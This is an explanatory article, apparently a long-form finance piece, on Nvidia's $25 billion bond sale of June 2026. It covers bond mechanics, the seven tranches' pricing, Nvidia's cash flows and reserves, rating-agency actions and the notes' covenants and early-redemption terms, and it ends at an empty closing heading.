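# Why cash-rich Nvidia borrowed $25 billion in bonds in June 2026

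## What Nvidia sold, and the bond terms needed to follow the sale

On 15 June 2026 Nvidia, the American company whose chips do much of the world's AI computing, borrowed $25 billion by selling bonds. Nvidia's *Pricing Term Sheet* (2026) lists seven tranches, separate sets of notes that fall due between 2028 and 2056, so the company took on interest payments for up to thirty years. It was Nvidia's first bond sale in five years, and *Nvidia raises over €21.5bn in first bond sale since 2021* (Mealha, 2026) ranked it among the year's largest by a technology company. Unlike most companies that borrow on this scale, Nvidia did not look short of cash. In the three months to 26 April 2026 its operations brought in $50.3 billion and it spent $1.8 billion on property, equipment and intangible assets, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator. That left free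 cash flow of about $48.6 billion for the quarter, nearly twice the amount it borrowed.

### How a bond works

A bond is a loan cut into pieces that investors can trade. Nvidia's filings use the word "notes", which here means the same thing. Take an invented note with a face value of $1,000, a life of two years and a coupon of 4%. The coupon is the fixed yearly interest as a percentage of face value, so the holder receives $40 after one year, then $40 plus the original $1,000 after two. (Nvidia's notes pay half the coupon every six months, but yearly payments keep the arithmetic short.)

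The price is what a buyer pays for those payments, and it need not be $1,000. Dealers quote it as a percentage of face value, so that a price of 99.5 means $995. The yield is the yearly return to a buyer who pays the price and then holds the note to the end. Formally, it is the rate y that makes this equation true:

price = 40 / (1 + y) + 1,040 / (1 + y)²

At a price of $1,000 the yield is 4%, the same as the coupon. If market yields rise and investors can get 5% on other equally safe two-year notes, nobody will pay $1,000 for the old note, because its $40 a year is $10 less than the others pay on $1,000. With y at 0.05, the equation gives a price of $981.41. The company still pays $40 a year, and a new buyer makes up the missing interest by paying $18.59 less than the $1,000 the note repays at maturity.

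The longer a note has left to run, the more its price falls when yields rise. If the invented note had thirty years left instead of two, the buyer would miss out on $10 a year for thirty years, and the same rise in yields would push the price down to about $846. Whoever holds the note at the time bears the loss, while the borrower's payments don't change.

A yield of 4% might be high or low depending on the day, so investors compare it with the yield on a Treasury, a US government bond, of similar maturity. The difference is called the spread. If a two-year Treasury yields 3.8%, the invented note has a spread of 0.2 percentage points, or 20 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The spread compensates the investor mainly for the risk that the company fails to repay and for the difficulty of selling a company's notes as quickly as a Treasury. Twenty basis points on $1,000 is $2 a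 year, while a single basis point on $25 billion is $2.5 million a year.

A new note's terms are set in roughly this order: the Treasury yield, the spread, and the coupon. Nvidia's *Pricing Term Sheet* (2016) lists the terms of a ten-year note that was still outstanding when the company returned to the market in June 2026. The matching Treasury yielded 1.724% when the note was priced. Nvidia and its banks settled on a spread of 150 basis points, which made the note's yield 3.224%. They rounded the coupon down to 3.20%, so investors paid slightly less than face value, $997.96 for every $1,000.

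### Ratings and the banks

Most investors start from the letter grades that rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P assign, rather than working out for themselves how likely a company is to repay. Grades of BBB- or higher on S&P's scale, or Baa3 or higher on Moody's, count as investment grade, and anything lower is "high-yield" or "junk". Many insurers and pension funds have rules that limit or forbid holdings below investment grade. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2016) also includes this threshold in its note terms, under which Nvidia would have to offer to buy the notes back at 101% of face value if someone took the company over and both agencies then cut the notes below investment grade.

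In 2016 that clause covered a fairly realistic possibility, since S&P rated the notes BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. Moody's rated them two notches higher, at Baa1. By June 2026 Nvidia expected ratings of AA from S&P and Aa1 from Moody's, one notch below Moody's top rating.

Nvidia sold the notes in June through banks, as companies usually do. Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley ran the sale as book-running managers. Banks in that role collect investors' bids in an order book and use it to settle the size and price with the company. Citigroup and HSBC were co-managers. The contract attached to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026) then committed the five banks to buy all $25 billion of notes themselves: 29% for Goldman Sachs, 28% each for J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley, and 7.5% each for Citigroup and HSBC.

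The banks earn their fee by buying the notes from Nvidia at slightly below the public price and reselling them at that price. In June the gap ranged from 0.08% of face value on the two-year notes to 0.40% on the thirty-year notes, for a total of about $47 million across the seven tranches, or 0.19% of the sum borrowed. In exchange, the banks take the risk that buyers withdraw before the resale. That risk is modest because the banks already have orders from investors, and the contract reduces it further. Nvidia and the banks fixed the price on 15 June and exchanged notes for money on 18 June. The banks could have refused to complete the purchase if, between those dates, a rating agency had downgraded Nvidia's debt or there had been a general suspension of trading on the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq.

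Nvidia could launch and price the sale within a day because it already had a standing registration with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Large, established companies can file one in advance and sell securities under it when conditions suit them, so Nvidia was largely free to choose the date.

### What Nvidia had borrowed before

All the older notes still listed in Nvidia's 2026 accounts came from three earlier sales totaling $12 billion. In the first, in September 2016, the company sold $1 billion of five-year notes with a 2.20% coupon and $1 billion of the ten-year notes described above. Nvidia wanted part of that money available to repay convertible notes due in 2018, which holders could exchange for shares. It named dividends and share repurchases as possible uses for the rest.

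The second sale came on 26 March 2020, in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. Nvidia's *Transaction Overview* (2020) has four tranches that add up to $5 billion, all of them long:

- $1.5 billion due in 2030, with a 2.85% coupon
- $1 billion due in 2040, with a 3.50% coupon
- $2 billion due in 2050, also at 3.50%
- $500 million due in 2060, at 3.70%

The third sale, on 14 June 2021, also raised $5 billion, but mostly for shorter periods and at lower rates than the 2016 and 2020 notes. Nvidia's *Transaction Overview* (2021) lists four tranches of $1.25 billion each, due in 2023, 2024, 2028 and 2031, with coupons of 0.309%, 0.584%, 1.55% and 2.00%.

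All four sales, including the one in 2026, had a ten-year tranche, so the spreads on the ten-year notes can be compared. The spread was 150 basis points in 2016, 205 in March 2020, 55 in 2021 and 50 in 2026. It was wider in 2020 than in 2016, even though Nvidia's ratings had improved to A- at S&P and A3 at Moody's, because investors that month were wary of lending to almost any company. A spread therefore reflects market conditions at the time of the sale as well as the borrower's credit.

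Nvidia's ten-year notes in June 2026 had the narrowest spread of the four sales but the highest yield, 4.973%, because the Treasury yield was 4.473%. In 2020 the spread was wide, but Nvidia paid only 2.893% because the Treasury yield was 0.843%. Nvidia's borrowing costs rose between the two sales because the US government's borrowing costs rose by more than Nvidia's spread narrowed.

Three of the ten notes from the earlier sales, totaling $3.5 billion, had matured by 2026: the five-year notes issued in 2016 and the two shortest tranches issued in 2021. The remaining seven had a total face value of $8.5 billion on 26 April 2026.

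| Notes | Sold | Face value ($ million) | Spread at sale (basis points) | Effective interest rate | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.20% due 2026 | September 2016 | 1,000 | 150 | 3.31% | 0.4 |
| 1.55% due 2028 | June 2021 | 1,250 | 40 | 1.64% | 2.1 |
| 2.85% due 2030 | March 2020 | 1,500 | 205 | 2.93% | 3.9 |
| 2.00% due 2031 | June 2021 | 1,250 | 55 | 2.09% | 5.1 |
| 3.50% due 2040 | March 2020 | 1,000 | 205 | 3.54% | 13.9 |
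| 3.50% due 2050 | March 2020 | 2,000 | 205 | 3.54% | 23.9 |
| 3.70% due 2060 | March 2020 | 500 | 225 | 3.73% | 34.0 |
| Total | | 8,500 | | | |

The effective rate is slightly above the coupon in every row because it also includes the cost of issuing the notes and the small discount at which Nvidia sold them.

Nvidia could easily service this debt. The coupons on all seven notes average 2.85% and total about $243 million a year. In the spring of 2026, Nvidia's operations brought in more than that in half a day. Only the $1 billion due in September 2026 had to be repaid within a year. The June sale was more than twice as large as the three earlier ones combined, and it raised the face value of Nvidia's notes from $8.5 billion to $33.5 billion.

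The old notes are also a real example of prices falling as yields rise. Nvidia estimated their market value in April at $7.4 billion, about 13% below face value. They lost value because yields had risen since 2020 and 2021, even though agencies rated Nvidia's credit far higher than when it sold the notes. An investor who could earn around 5% on a new long-term note would pay much less than $1,000 for one that pays $35 a year until 2050. Nvidia benefits at the holders' expense, because it still has the use of the money it borrowed at rates it could no longer get.

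### The commercial paper program

Besides bonds, large companies can sell investors commercial paper, which is unsecured debt usually repaid within months. Companies use it to cover expenses that come due before their income arrives. A company sets up a program with a borrowing limit and then sells paper under it whenever it wants cash, so the program adds no debt until the company sells some.

For years, the limit on Nvidia's commercial paper program was small for a company of its size. In January 2026 Nvidia raised it from $575 million to $25 billion, according to the debt note from its annual report on edgar.tools (2026). Nvidia had sold no paper under the program by 26 April. The company said the program was for general corporate purposes, and it could borrow the full amount at once or in parts.

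So the company had widened its access to borrowed money about five months before the bond sale, at a time when it was not using even the small program it had. That makes it hard to read the June sale as a sudden reaction to something that happened in the spring. It also counts against a simple shortage of cash, since a company that needed money for a few months could have turned to the unused program first. (The ceiling is the same figure as the bond sale, $25 billion, which may be no more than a coincidence.)

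This evidence is limited, however, because the program's ceiling did not commit anyone to lend, and Nvidia would still have had to find buyers for each batch of commercial paper. The program also could not have substituted for the notes, because commercial paper would have come due within months, and Nvidia would then have had to repay it or replace it at the market rate. The notes it sold in June provided money at fixed rates for terms ranging from two to thirty years.

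## How much cash Nvidia earned and held before the sale

Cash and cash equivalents were only a small part of what Nvidia could have spent at short notice. Reuters' *Nvidia to raise $25 billion in first corporate bond sale* (2026) put them at $13.24 billion at the end of April. Nvidia borrowed almost twice that amount, so on that figure alone it looks as if the company needed the money.

### What Nvidia held in April

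The Reuters figure matches the balance sheet in Nvidia's quarterly report for the three months to 26 April 2026. Of the $13.2 billion, about $10.2 billion was in money market funds, which hold very short-term debt and pay investors back on demand. Another $2.1 billion was in certificates of deposit and in bonds close to maturity, which left little in bank accounts. Accountants count these holdings as cash equivalents because their value hardly changes and the holder can turn them into cash almost at once.

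Nvidia had a further $37.1 billion in marketable debt securities, which are bonds it could sell on any working day. They included $21.4 billion of Treasuries, $13.6 billion of other companies' bonds and $2.0 billion of US government agency bonds. Selling them would have cost Nvidia very little. Nearly two-thirds of its debt securities were due within a year and the rest within five, so changes in yields had barely affected their prices. Unrealized losses on all of them came to $17 million.

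Nvidia held $50.3 billion in cash and marketable debt securities, which is the best single measure of its reserve. It could have used $25 billion of that and still had $25.3 billion left.

Apart from about $1.7 billion, Nvidia could use substantially all of its foreign cash and bonds in the US without paying more federal income tax. Before the US changed its tax law in 2017, some cash-rich American companies borrowed at home to avoid heavy tax on bringing foreign profits back, but Nvidia didn't have that reason to borrow in 2026.

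Nvidia also counted $30.2 billion of marketable shares among its sources of liquidity, but they were much less useful as a reserve. Short-term lock-ups, agreements that bar an investor from selling for a set period, covered $27.4 billion of them, leaving about $2.8 billion that Nvidia was free to sell. The balance sheet has another $8.9 billion of listed shares under "other assets" because their lock-ups run as late as December 2027. Share prices also move far more than the prices of short-term bonds, and Nvidia estimated that a 10% fall in its listed holdings would have cost it $3.9 billion.

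Some of the restrictions probably ended soon afterward. Nvidia (2026) reported in August that it received $7.2 billion from selling equity securities in the quarter to 26 July, well above the $2.8 billion that was free of lock-ups in April. But it spent $15.8 billion on new equity that quarter, so it still bought more than it sold.

The hardest holdings to sell were the stakes in private companies and infrastructure funds, which stood at $43.4 billion, up from $22.3 billion in January. Including its listed shares, Nvidia had about $82.5 billion in the equity of other businesses, compared with $50.3 billion in cash and bonds. Nvidia's "cash pile" can therefore mean anything from $13 billion to more than $80 billion, depending on whether it includes the bonds and the marketable shares.

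Nvidia's cash and marketable debt securities exceeded the $8.5 billion face value of its notes by $41.8 billion. The June sale hardly changed that difference on the day, because cash and debt rose by nearly the same amount. In the quarterly report, management wrote that Nvidia had enough liquidity for at least the next twelve months and the foreseeable future, and that it kept its access to outside capital under review. The statement about liquidity suggests that management did not expect to run short of cash within weeks.

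### Profit that was not cash

Nvidia's operating income, which is revenue minus the costs of running the business, was $53.5 billion in the quarter. Its net income was higher, at $58.3 billion. At most companies, net income is lower than operating income because it is what remains after interest and tax.

Nvidia's net income was higher than its operating income because of gains on its investments. It earned $540 million in interest, incurred $102 million in interest expense, and recorded $15.9 billion of other income, almost all of it gains on shares. These items brought income before tax to $69.9 billion, and $11.6 billion of tax left net income of $58.3 billion.

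About $13.4 billion of the gains came from listed shares whose market price had risen. Nvidia has to count such a rise as income even if it sells nothing. Another $2.6 billion came from stakes in private companies, which Nvidia marks up when a comparable deal in the same company is done at a higher price. Neither kind of gain brought in cash, and lock-ups restricted the sale of most of the listed shares that had risen. The gains could also reverse. Nvidia had a small loss on its equity holdings in the same quarter a year earlier.

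Nvidia (2026) reported in its 20 May earnings release that net income was $45.5 billion without the investment gains and a few smaller items. That figure is a better measure of what the chip business earned after tax, and it is still well above the $25 billion Nvidia borrowed.

### From profit to free cash flow

The cash flow statement starts with the $58.3 billion of net income and adjusts it for items that did not involve cash. Nvidia subtracts the $15.9 billion of gains on shares, then adds back costs it recorded without paying cash in the quarter, chiefly $1.9 billion of pay in shares, $1.6 billion of deferred tax and $1.0 billion of depreciation and amortization. After a small further adjustment, the result is $46.8 billion.

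The remaining adjustment is for the timing of payments. Nvidia spent $4.4 billion building up its inventories, and customers owed it $2.2 billion more than in January. But its own unpaid bills and taxes grew faster, which temporarily kept cash in the company. Together, the timing items added $3.5 billion, bringing operating cash flow to $50.3 billion.

To get free cash flow, Nvidia subtracts its spending on property, equipment and intangible assets, along with a small amount of principal it repaid on earlier purchases of such assets. In millions of dollars:

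50,344 − 1,757 − 33 = 48,554

At that rate, the business would have generated the $25 billion that Nvidia borrowed in June in about 47 days.

That comparison makes Nvidia look somewhat better than it should, because the quarter was unusually good for cash. Nvidia had no federal income tax installments due in the first quarter and two due in the second. Its taxes payable rose from $2.7 billion to $10.6 billion during the first quarter. If taxes payable had not risen, free cash flow would have been about $40.6 billion.

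Unpaid invoices also fell from 51 days' worth of sales to 45, partly because customers paid invoices that were not due until the following quarter, according to finance chief Colette Kress's commentary on the results. Six days of sales that quarter were worth roughly $5 billion. Subtracting that as well leaves free cash flow of around $35.5 billion, still about 1.4 times the bond sale.

Kress told investors on 20 May to expect a substantial increase in cash taxes and a return to more normal payment times. So when Nvidia went to the bond market on 15 June, it already knew that the current quarter would bring in less cash than the one before. Nvidia reported in August that free cash flow fell to $21.3 billion in the three months to 26 July, even though revenue grew by 18%. The largest drain on cash was a $22.3 billion rise in what customers owed. The $25 billion bond sale was larger than that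 quarter's free cash flow, but only about half the previous quarter's. Free cash flow averaged $34.9 billion over the two quarters.

The tax payments probably don't explain the borrowing, although they make a dip in cash more likely. Nvidia could have paid the entire $10.6 billion from its reserve and kept almost $40 billion. It also had little reason to borrow for up to thirty years to cover a bill due within weeks.

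### Where the quarter's money went

Nvidia's reserve grew by only $0.7 billion in three months, from $49.7 billion to $50.3 billion, although the company generated $48.6 billion of free cash flow in that period.

| February to April 2026 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Free cash flow | 48,554 |
| Buybacks of Nvidia's own shares | −19,312 |
| Stakes in private companies and funds | −18,582 |
| Marketable securities (all shares) | −8,000 |
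| Taxes on employees' share awards | −2,129 |
| Dividends | −243 |
| Acquisitions and other payments | −168 |
| Received from employee stock plans | +515 |
| Received from sales of private stakes | +26 |
| Changes in the value of bonds held | +4 |
| Rise in cash and marketable debt | 665 |

Nvidia spent the whole $8.0 billion on shares. The cash flow statement for the quarter doesn't show this, because it combines purchases of marketable debt and equity in a single line. The distinction matters because buying Treasuries would only have moved cash from one part of Nvidia's reserve to another. The August results list the two kinds of purchase separately, and the figure for debt securities is the same for the second quarter as for the first half, so Nvidia bought no bonds between late January and late April. About $2 billion of its existing bonds matured or were sold without being replaced,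 so its marketable debt shrank while its cash rose.

Nvidia invested $26.6 billion in the equity of private and listed companies in one quarter, more than the $25 billion it borrowed in June. Of every $100 of free cash flow, it spent about $55 on investments and $40 on buybacks, and added $1.40 to the reserve.

The main change from a year earlier was in Nvidia's investments in private companies. In the same quarter of 2025, Nvidia had free cash flow of $26.1 billion and spent $14.1 billion on buybacks and $0.6 billion on private companies. A year later, its free cash flow had grown by 86% and its private investments almost 29-fold. Its reserve had shrunk slightly over the year, from $52.4 billion.

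Nvidia generated a lot of cash but was spending nearly all of it, which makes the borrowing less puzzling than the headline comparison suggests. It was not short of cash, however, because it chose to make these investments and can suspend its buybacks at any time. Skipping one quarter's buybacks and a third of its equity purchases would have freed more than $25 billion. Still, judging by these cash flows, Nvidia could not keep investing and buying back shares at the spring's pace through a quarter of weak cash flow without drawing on its reserve or raising money elsewhere.

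### Interest cover

Lenders often judge whether a company can afford its debt by its interest cover, which is operating income divided by interest expense. A cover of 1 would mean that interest consumed the company's entire operating income. For Nvidia in the quarter to April, in millions of dollars:

53,536 / 102 ≈ 525

Using operating income excludes the $15.9 billion of investment gains, so the result does not depend on share prices. If anything, it overstates the burden of the notes, because their coupons came to only about $61 million a quarter and part of the remaining interest expense was an accounting charge on money Nvidia still owed for acquisitions.

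At the coupons in Nvidia's term sheet, the new notes add about $1.21 billion of interest a year, or $302 million a quarter. With that included, and operating income unchanged:

53,536 / (102 + 302) ≈ 132

The sale cut Nvidia's interest cover, the ratio of operating income to interest expense, by three-quarters but left it extremely high. If operating income fell by 90%, it would still be 13 times the interest expense. Nvidia's existing cash and bonds also earned $540 million of interest in the quarter, more than the $404 million the enlarged debt would cost, and that excludes any income from the borrowed money.

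Interest cover leaves out repayment of the notes, but their maturities are spread widely. Repayments peak in 2031, when $4 billion of the new notes and $1.25 billion of the old ones fall due. In the spring of 2026, Nvidia generated that combined $5.25 billion in free cash flow in about ten days.

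## The seven sets of notes: price, interest and lenders' rights

Nvidia divided the $25 billion into seven tranches of between $3 billion and $4 billion each, so an investor could lend to it for anything from two years to thirty. The banks narrowed the spreads during the day of the sale, and Nvidia then filed these final terms:

| Due in June | Size ($ billion) | Coupon | Offer price (% of face value) | Yield | Matching Treasury yield | Spread (basis points) |
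|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 3.5 | 4.250% | 99.957 | 4.273% | 4.073% | 20 |
| 2029 | 3.5 | 4.350% | 99.953 | 4.367% | 4.117% | 25 |
| 2031 | 4.0 | 4.500% | 99.810 | 4.543% | 4.193% | 35 |
| 2033 | 3.5 | 4.750% | 99.847 | 4.776% | 4.326% | 45 |
| 2036 | 4.0 | 4.950% | 99.821 | 4.973% | 4.473% | 50 |
| 2046 | 3.0 | 5.550% | 99.630 | 5.581% | 4.981% | 60 |
| 2056 | 3.5 | 5.625% | 99.957 | 5.628% | 4.978% | 65 |

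The thirty-year notes, due in 2056, yielded 1.355 percentage points more than the two-year notes. About two-thirds of that difference came from higher Treasury yields and the rest from Nvidia's wider spread over Treasuries. The thirty-year Treasury yielded slightly less than the twenty-year one, however, so the extra yield on Nvidia's thirty-year notes over its twenty-year notes came entirely from a wider spread.

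### From the Treasury yield to the price

The 2036 notes show how the columns are related. The matching Treasury yielded 4.473%, and adding the spread of 50 basis points gave Nvidia's notes a yield of 4.973%. As it had with its ten-year notes in 2016, Nvidia rounded the coupon down, this time to 4.950%, so the notes were priced slightly below face value.

The missing interest determines how much lower. A yield of 4.973% on $1,000 is $49.73 a year, and the coupon pays $49.50. The buyer is short by 23 cents a year, or 11.5 cents every half-year, for twenty half-years. That adds up to $2.30, but most of it lies years in the future and is worth less today. Discounting each 11.5 cents at half the yearly yield gives:

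0.115 × (1 − 1.024865⁻²⁰) / 0.024865 ≈ 1.80

Investors paid $998.21 per $1,000, which is within a cent of that result.

The other discounts work the same way. The 2046 notes had the largest, $3.70 per $1,000, because their coupon was 0.031 percentage points below the yield and the shortfall lasts twenty years. The coupon on the 2056 notes was only 0.003 percentage points below the yield, so the discount was 43 cents per $1,000, even over thirty years.

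### What the whole sale costs

Each tranche's yearly interest is its size multiplied by its coupon. In millions of dollars, from the 2028 notes to the 2056 notes:

148.75 + 152.25 + 180.00 + 166.25 + 198.00 + 166.50 + 196.88 = 1,208.63

Nvidia pays about $1.21 billion a year in interest while all seven sets of notes are outstanding. That is an average coupon of 4.83% on the $25 billion it borrowed.

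The other averages also weight each tranche by its size, in billions of dollars. For the yield:

(3.5 × 4.273 + 3.5 × 4.367 + 4 × 4.543 + 3.5 × 4.776 + 4 × 4.973 + 3 × 5.581 + 3.5 × 5.628) / 25 = 4.86%

For the maturity in years:

(3.5 × 2 + 3.5 × 3 + 4 × 5 + 3.5 × 7 + 4 × 10 + 3 × 20 + 3.5 × 30) / 25 = 10.7

And for the spread in basis points:

(3.5 × 20 + 3.5 × 25 + 4 × 35 + 3.5 × 45 + 4 × 50 + 3 × 60 + 3.5 × 65) / 25 = 42.5

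Nvidia pays roughly $106 million a year more in interest (42.5 basis points on $25 billion) than the US government would have paid to borrow the same sums for the same periods.

The yearly cost of $106 million lasts only until June 2028, when the first tranche falls due. The cost then shrinks, but the average spread on the remaining notes rises because the notes with the narrowest spreads mature first. If Nvidia repays every tranche on its due date, it will have paid about $14.0 billion in interest by 2056, including roughly $1.5 billion above Treasury yields. The thirty-year notes account for 42% of the total interest, though they raised 14% of the money.

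Nvidia's net proceeds before expenses were $24,916.78 million, which is $83.22 million less than the notes' $25 billion face value. The small price discounts in the table account for $35.87 million of the difference, and the banks' fee accounts for the remaining $47.35 million.

Unlike the fee, the discounts are not really a selling cost, because Nvidia recovers their value over time by paying slightly lower coupons than it would have paid on notes sold at exactly $1,000. Spread over the average maturity of 10.7 years, the fee adds less than 2 basis points a year to Nvidia's borrowing cost. Legal, accounting and filing costs are extra.

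### Why the spread rises with maturity

The longer a loan runs, the more time the borrower has to get into trouble. Nvidia will probably still be selling similar products to much the same customers two years after the sale, but nobody can confidently say that about 2056.

A rough calculation shows what chance of default the spreads would cover. Assume that holders would recover 40% of face value after a default, a common rule of thumb for unsecured debt, and so lose 60%. The spread then offsets the expected loss if the yearly chance of default is about the spread divided by 0.6. For the two-year notes:

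0.20% / 0.60 ≈ 0.33% a year

For the thirty-year notes:

0.65% / 0.60 ≈ 1.08% a year

A 1.08% chance of default each year amounts to about a 28% chance over thirty years. Buyers of the 2056 notes may have thought default less likely than that, because the spread also compensates them for other things, such as the difficulty of selling the notes quickly. An investor who puts the chance well below 28% and plans to hold the notes to maturity would expect the spread to more than cover the expected loss from default.

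Investors who might sell before maturity also have to think about the price. If Nvidia's spreads had widened by half a percentage point just after the sale, with Treasury yields unchanged, the two-year notes would have lost about $9 per $1,000 and the thirty-year notes about $68. A holder of the longest notes could therefore lose more than a year's interest if investors' opinion of Nvidia worsened, even if the company never missed a payment.

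The spread rises by 30 basis points from two years to ten, but by only 15 over the next twenty years. One possible reason is that insurers and pension funds, which have payments to make decades from now, want long notes from strong companies and accept relatively little extra yield for the additional years.

### The ratings in June

Nvidia expected an Aa1 rating with a positive outlook from Moody's and an AA rating with a stable outlook from S&P. Aa1 is the second-highest grade on Moody's scale and AA the third-highest on S&P's, so Moody's had a slightly better opinion of Nvidia. An outlook indicates how the agency thinks the rating is likely to move over the next year or two. Neither a rating nor an outlook shows whether a note is cheap or expensive.

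S&P raised Nvidia's credit rating from AA- to AA on the Thursday before the Monday sale because demand for AI systems had grown much faster than it expected, according to Asianet Newsable. S&P forecast that Nvidia's revenue would rise from $216 billion in fiscal 2026 to $394 billion in fiscal 2027 and $544 billion in fiscal 2028. It expected free cash flow to rise from $97 billion to $196 billion and then $276 billion over the same period. It also thought that Nvidia's frequent new chip generations protected the company's lead and pricing power.

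S&P counted $81 billion of cash and securities against $8.5 billion of debt. The $81 billion matches Nvidia's cash, marketable bonds and marketable shares in April, so it apparently includes the $27.4 billion of shares that Nvidia could not yet sell. Nvidia's position looks very comfortable even without the shares, since its $50.3 billion of cash and bonds was almost six times its debt.

S&P's main worries were about risks outside Nvidia's control. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's advanced chips, and more than 90% of TSMC's capacity is in Taiwan, where a conflict, an earthquake or a shortage of power or water could interrupt supply. S&P also noted that AI construction increasingly depends on whether Nvidia's customers can raise money and find enough electricity.

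Moody's also raised Nvidia's rating from Aa3 to Aa2 in March 2025, as *Moody’s lifts NVIDIA stock rating to Aa2, maintains positive outlook* (2025) reported, and by June 2026 the rating was one notch higher, at Aa1. Its reasons in 2025 were similar to those S&P gave later: Nvidia's lead in AI infrastructure, its growth prospects and its finances. Moody's also gave weight to research and development, on which Nvidia was spending about $15 billion a year.

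Nvidia's revenue has since been higher than S&P forecast. It was $81.6 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 and, as Nvidia reported in August, $96.2 billion in the second. International Business Times' *Nvidia Makes A Record $115.8 Billion In Revenue* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $115.8 billion and a company forecast of about $130 billion for the fourth. That would bring the year's total to about $424 billion, $30 billion more than S&P forecast.

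Free cash flow arrived more slowly. It came to $69.9 billion in the first half of the year, 36% of the $196 billion S&P expected for the full year. The two figures may not be exactly comparable, because S&P adjusts companies' figures in its own way. Lenders have some reason to care more about this comparison than the previous one, because Nvidia repays notes with cash.

### What lenders can and cannot demand

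The notes are senior unsecured debt. "Senior" means they rank equally with Nvidia's other ordinary debts, including the $8.5 billion of older notes, and ahead of the shareholders. "Unsecured" means Nvidia has pledged no assets to the holders. If it later pledged assets to another lender, that lender would have first claim on those assets.

Holders also rank behind the creditors of Nvidia's subsidiaries. The borrower is the parent company, NVIDIA Corporation, and its subsidiaries are separate companies that owe the noteholders nothing. If a subsidiary closed with $10 billion of assets and owed $7 billion to suppliers, employees and tax offices, those creditors would be paid first, and the parent, as owner, would receive the remaining $3 billion. Only that $3 billion would be available to the parent's own creditors, including the noteholders.

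In April Nvidia had $55.5 billion of liabilities apart from its notes, mostly suppliers' bills, accrued costs and other short-term obligations. The balance sheet combines the parent with its subsidiaries, so an investor cannot tell how much of that sum would be paid before the notes. The group's assets exceeded its liabilities by $195.5 billion. This large surplus helps protect noteholders, but $82.5 billion of the assets were shares in other businesses and $20.9 billion was goodwill, an accounting value for past acquisitions that cannot be sold separately. Both would probably be worth much less if Nvidia could not pay its debts.

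Lenders can also protect themselves with covenants, promises in the note contract that restrict what the borrower does. Nvidia's new notes have one principal covenant, which concerns mergers. Such a covenant usually lets a company merge or transfer substantially all its assets only if its successor takes over the debt. Without that protection, a borrower could move its business to another company and leave noteholders with a claim on a company with almost no assets.

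The notes set no limit on further borrowing, buybacks or dividends. Nvidia could therefore borrow another $25 billion or more and pay it all to shareholders without asking the noteholders. In May, according to Asianet Newsable, Nvidia had raised its quarterly dividend from $0.01 to $0.25 a share, or from about $1 billion a year to $24 billion, and had added $80 billion to its authorized buybacks. S&P knew about both decisions when it raised the rating.

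Strong companies can usually borrow on such loose terms because investors compete for their notes and expect them to protect their credit ratings. A company with a low credit rating often has to accept limits on its debt and on payments to shareholders. Nvidia's lenders are relying on its earnings and its management's judgment, as the contract gives them little protection.

### The agencies' doubts in November

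In August, S&P affirmed Nvidia's AA rating, according to ПРАЙМ's *S&P Global подтвердило кредитный рейтинг Nvidia на уровне "АА"* (2026), and Moody's affirmed its Aa1 rating with a positive outlook, according to 东方财富网's *穆迪确认英伟达Aa1评级 展望积极* (2026). Nvidia had already borrowed the $25 billion by then, so the extra debt did not change either rating.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive in mid-November amid reports about his personal conduct, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later. On 18 November, while he was out of office, Moody's lowered its outlook on Nvidia from positive to stable. El Financiero's *Nvidia pierde perspectiva positiva en su calificación crediticia tras salida de Huang* (2026) reported that Moody's kept the Aa1 rating but thought an upgrade unlikely in the next 12 to 18 months. According to El Imparcial's *Moody’s cambia a estable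 la perspectiva crediticia de Nvidia* (2026), Moody's was concerned that Nvidia had no formal succession plan and that its strategy and financial policies had become uncertain.

The notes leave financial policy, such as how much to borrow and how much to pay shareholders, entirely to Nvidia. A change of leadership therefore matters more to these lenders than it would if covenants restricted those decisions.

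On 25 November, after Huang's return, S&P placed the AA rating on CreditWatch negative, its list of ratings that it may cut soon, and allowed 90 days for the review, until late February 2027. International Business Times reported that S&P doubted the board's independence and thought the company relied too much on one person, and that Huang's return had settled neither concern. Faisal (2026) adds in *S&P Puts Nvidia's Credit Rating on Downgrade Watch* that S&P planned to meet the board and management to discuss oversight of executives and succession.

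According to trend.at's *S&P droht Nvidia nach Führungswirren mit Herabstufung* (2026), any cut would probably be a single notch, unless investigations or new revelations damage Nvidia's reputation or business. A one-notch cut would return the rating to AA-, where it stood until four days before the bond sale. The June notes might then lose value, and Nvidia would probably have to offer a wider spread the next time it borrowed.

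In November, neither agency gave a shortage of cash or heavy debt as a reason. Moody's still based the Aa1 rating on Nvidia's exceptional finances and its lead in computing and networking for AI data centers, according to 东方财富网's *穆迪将英伟达信用评级展望由正面调整为稳定* (2026).

### Repaying the notes early

Nvidia may repay any set of notes early, in whole or in part. For most of a note's life, Nvidia must then pay either its face value or the present value of its remaining payments, whichever is higher, plus any interest owed up to that day. The discount rate for the present value is the Treasury yield at the time, plus 5 basis points for the 2028 and 2029 notes or 10 basis points for the others. This is called make-whole redemption because it compensates holders for the interest they lose.

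Suppose Nvidia wants to repay the 2036 notes in June 2031. If the relevant Treasury yield has fallen to 3%, the discount rate is 3.10% and the remaining payments are worth about $1,081 per $1,000 of face value, which is what Nvidia has to pay. The premium uses up what it could have saved by borrowing again at lower rates. If the Treasury yield has risen to 6%, the payments are worth only about $953, but Nvidia still has to pay the full $1,000, so it would do better to leave the notes alone or buy some back from willing sellers at the market price.

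Early repayment is expensive even if Treasury yields don't move. Investors priced the thirty-year notes at 65 basis points over Treasuries, but the make-whole formula discounts the payments at only 10 basis points over. Redeeming those notes right after the sale would have cost Nvidia about $1,083 per $1,000 of face value, or roughly $290 million more than face value for the whole tranche.

For all but the 2028 notes, the premium disappears shortly before maturity. Nvidia can repay the 2029 and 2031 notes at face value in their last month, the 2033 notes in their last two months, the 2036 notes in their last three, and the 2046 and 2056 notes in their last six. These periods are meant to let Nvidia pick a good moment to raise replacement money without paying interest on both sets of notes for long.

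These terms make the notes poorly suited to borrowing for only a few months. They fit a company that intends to keep the money longer, but make-whole clauses are so common in investment-grade notes that they are weak evidence of Nvidia's plans. Holders have no matching option to end the loan early, so one who simply wants the money back has to find a buyer for the notes.

### Lending to Nvidia until 2056

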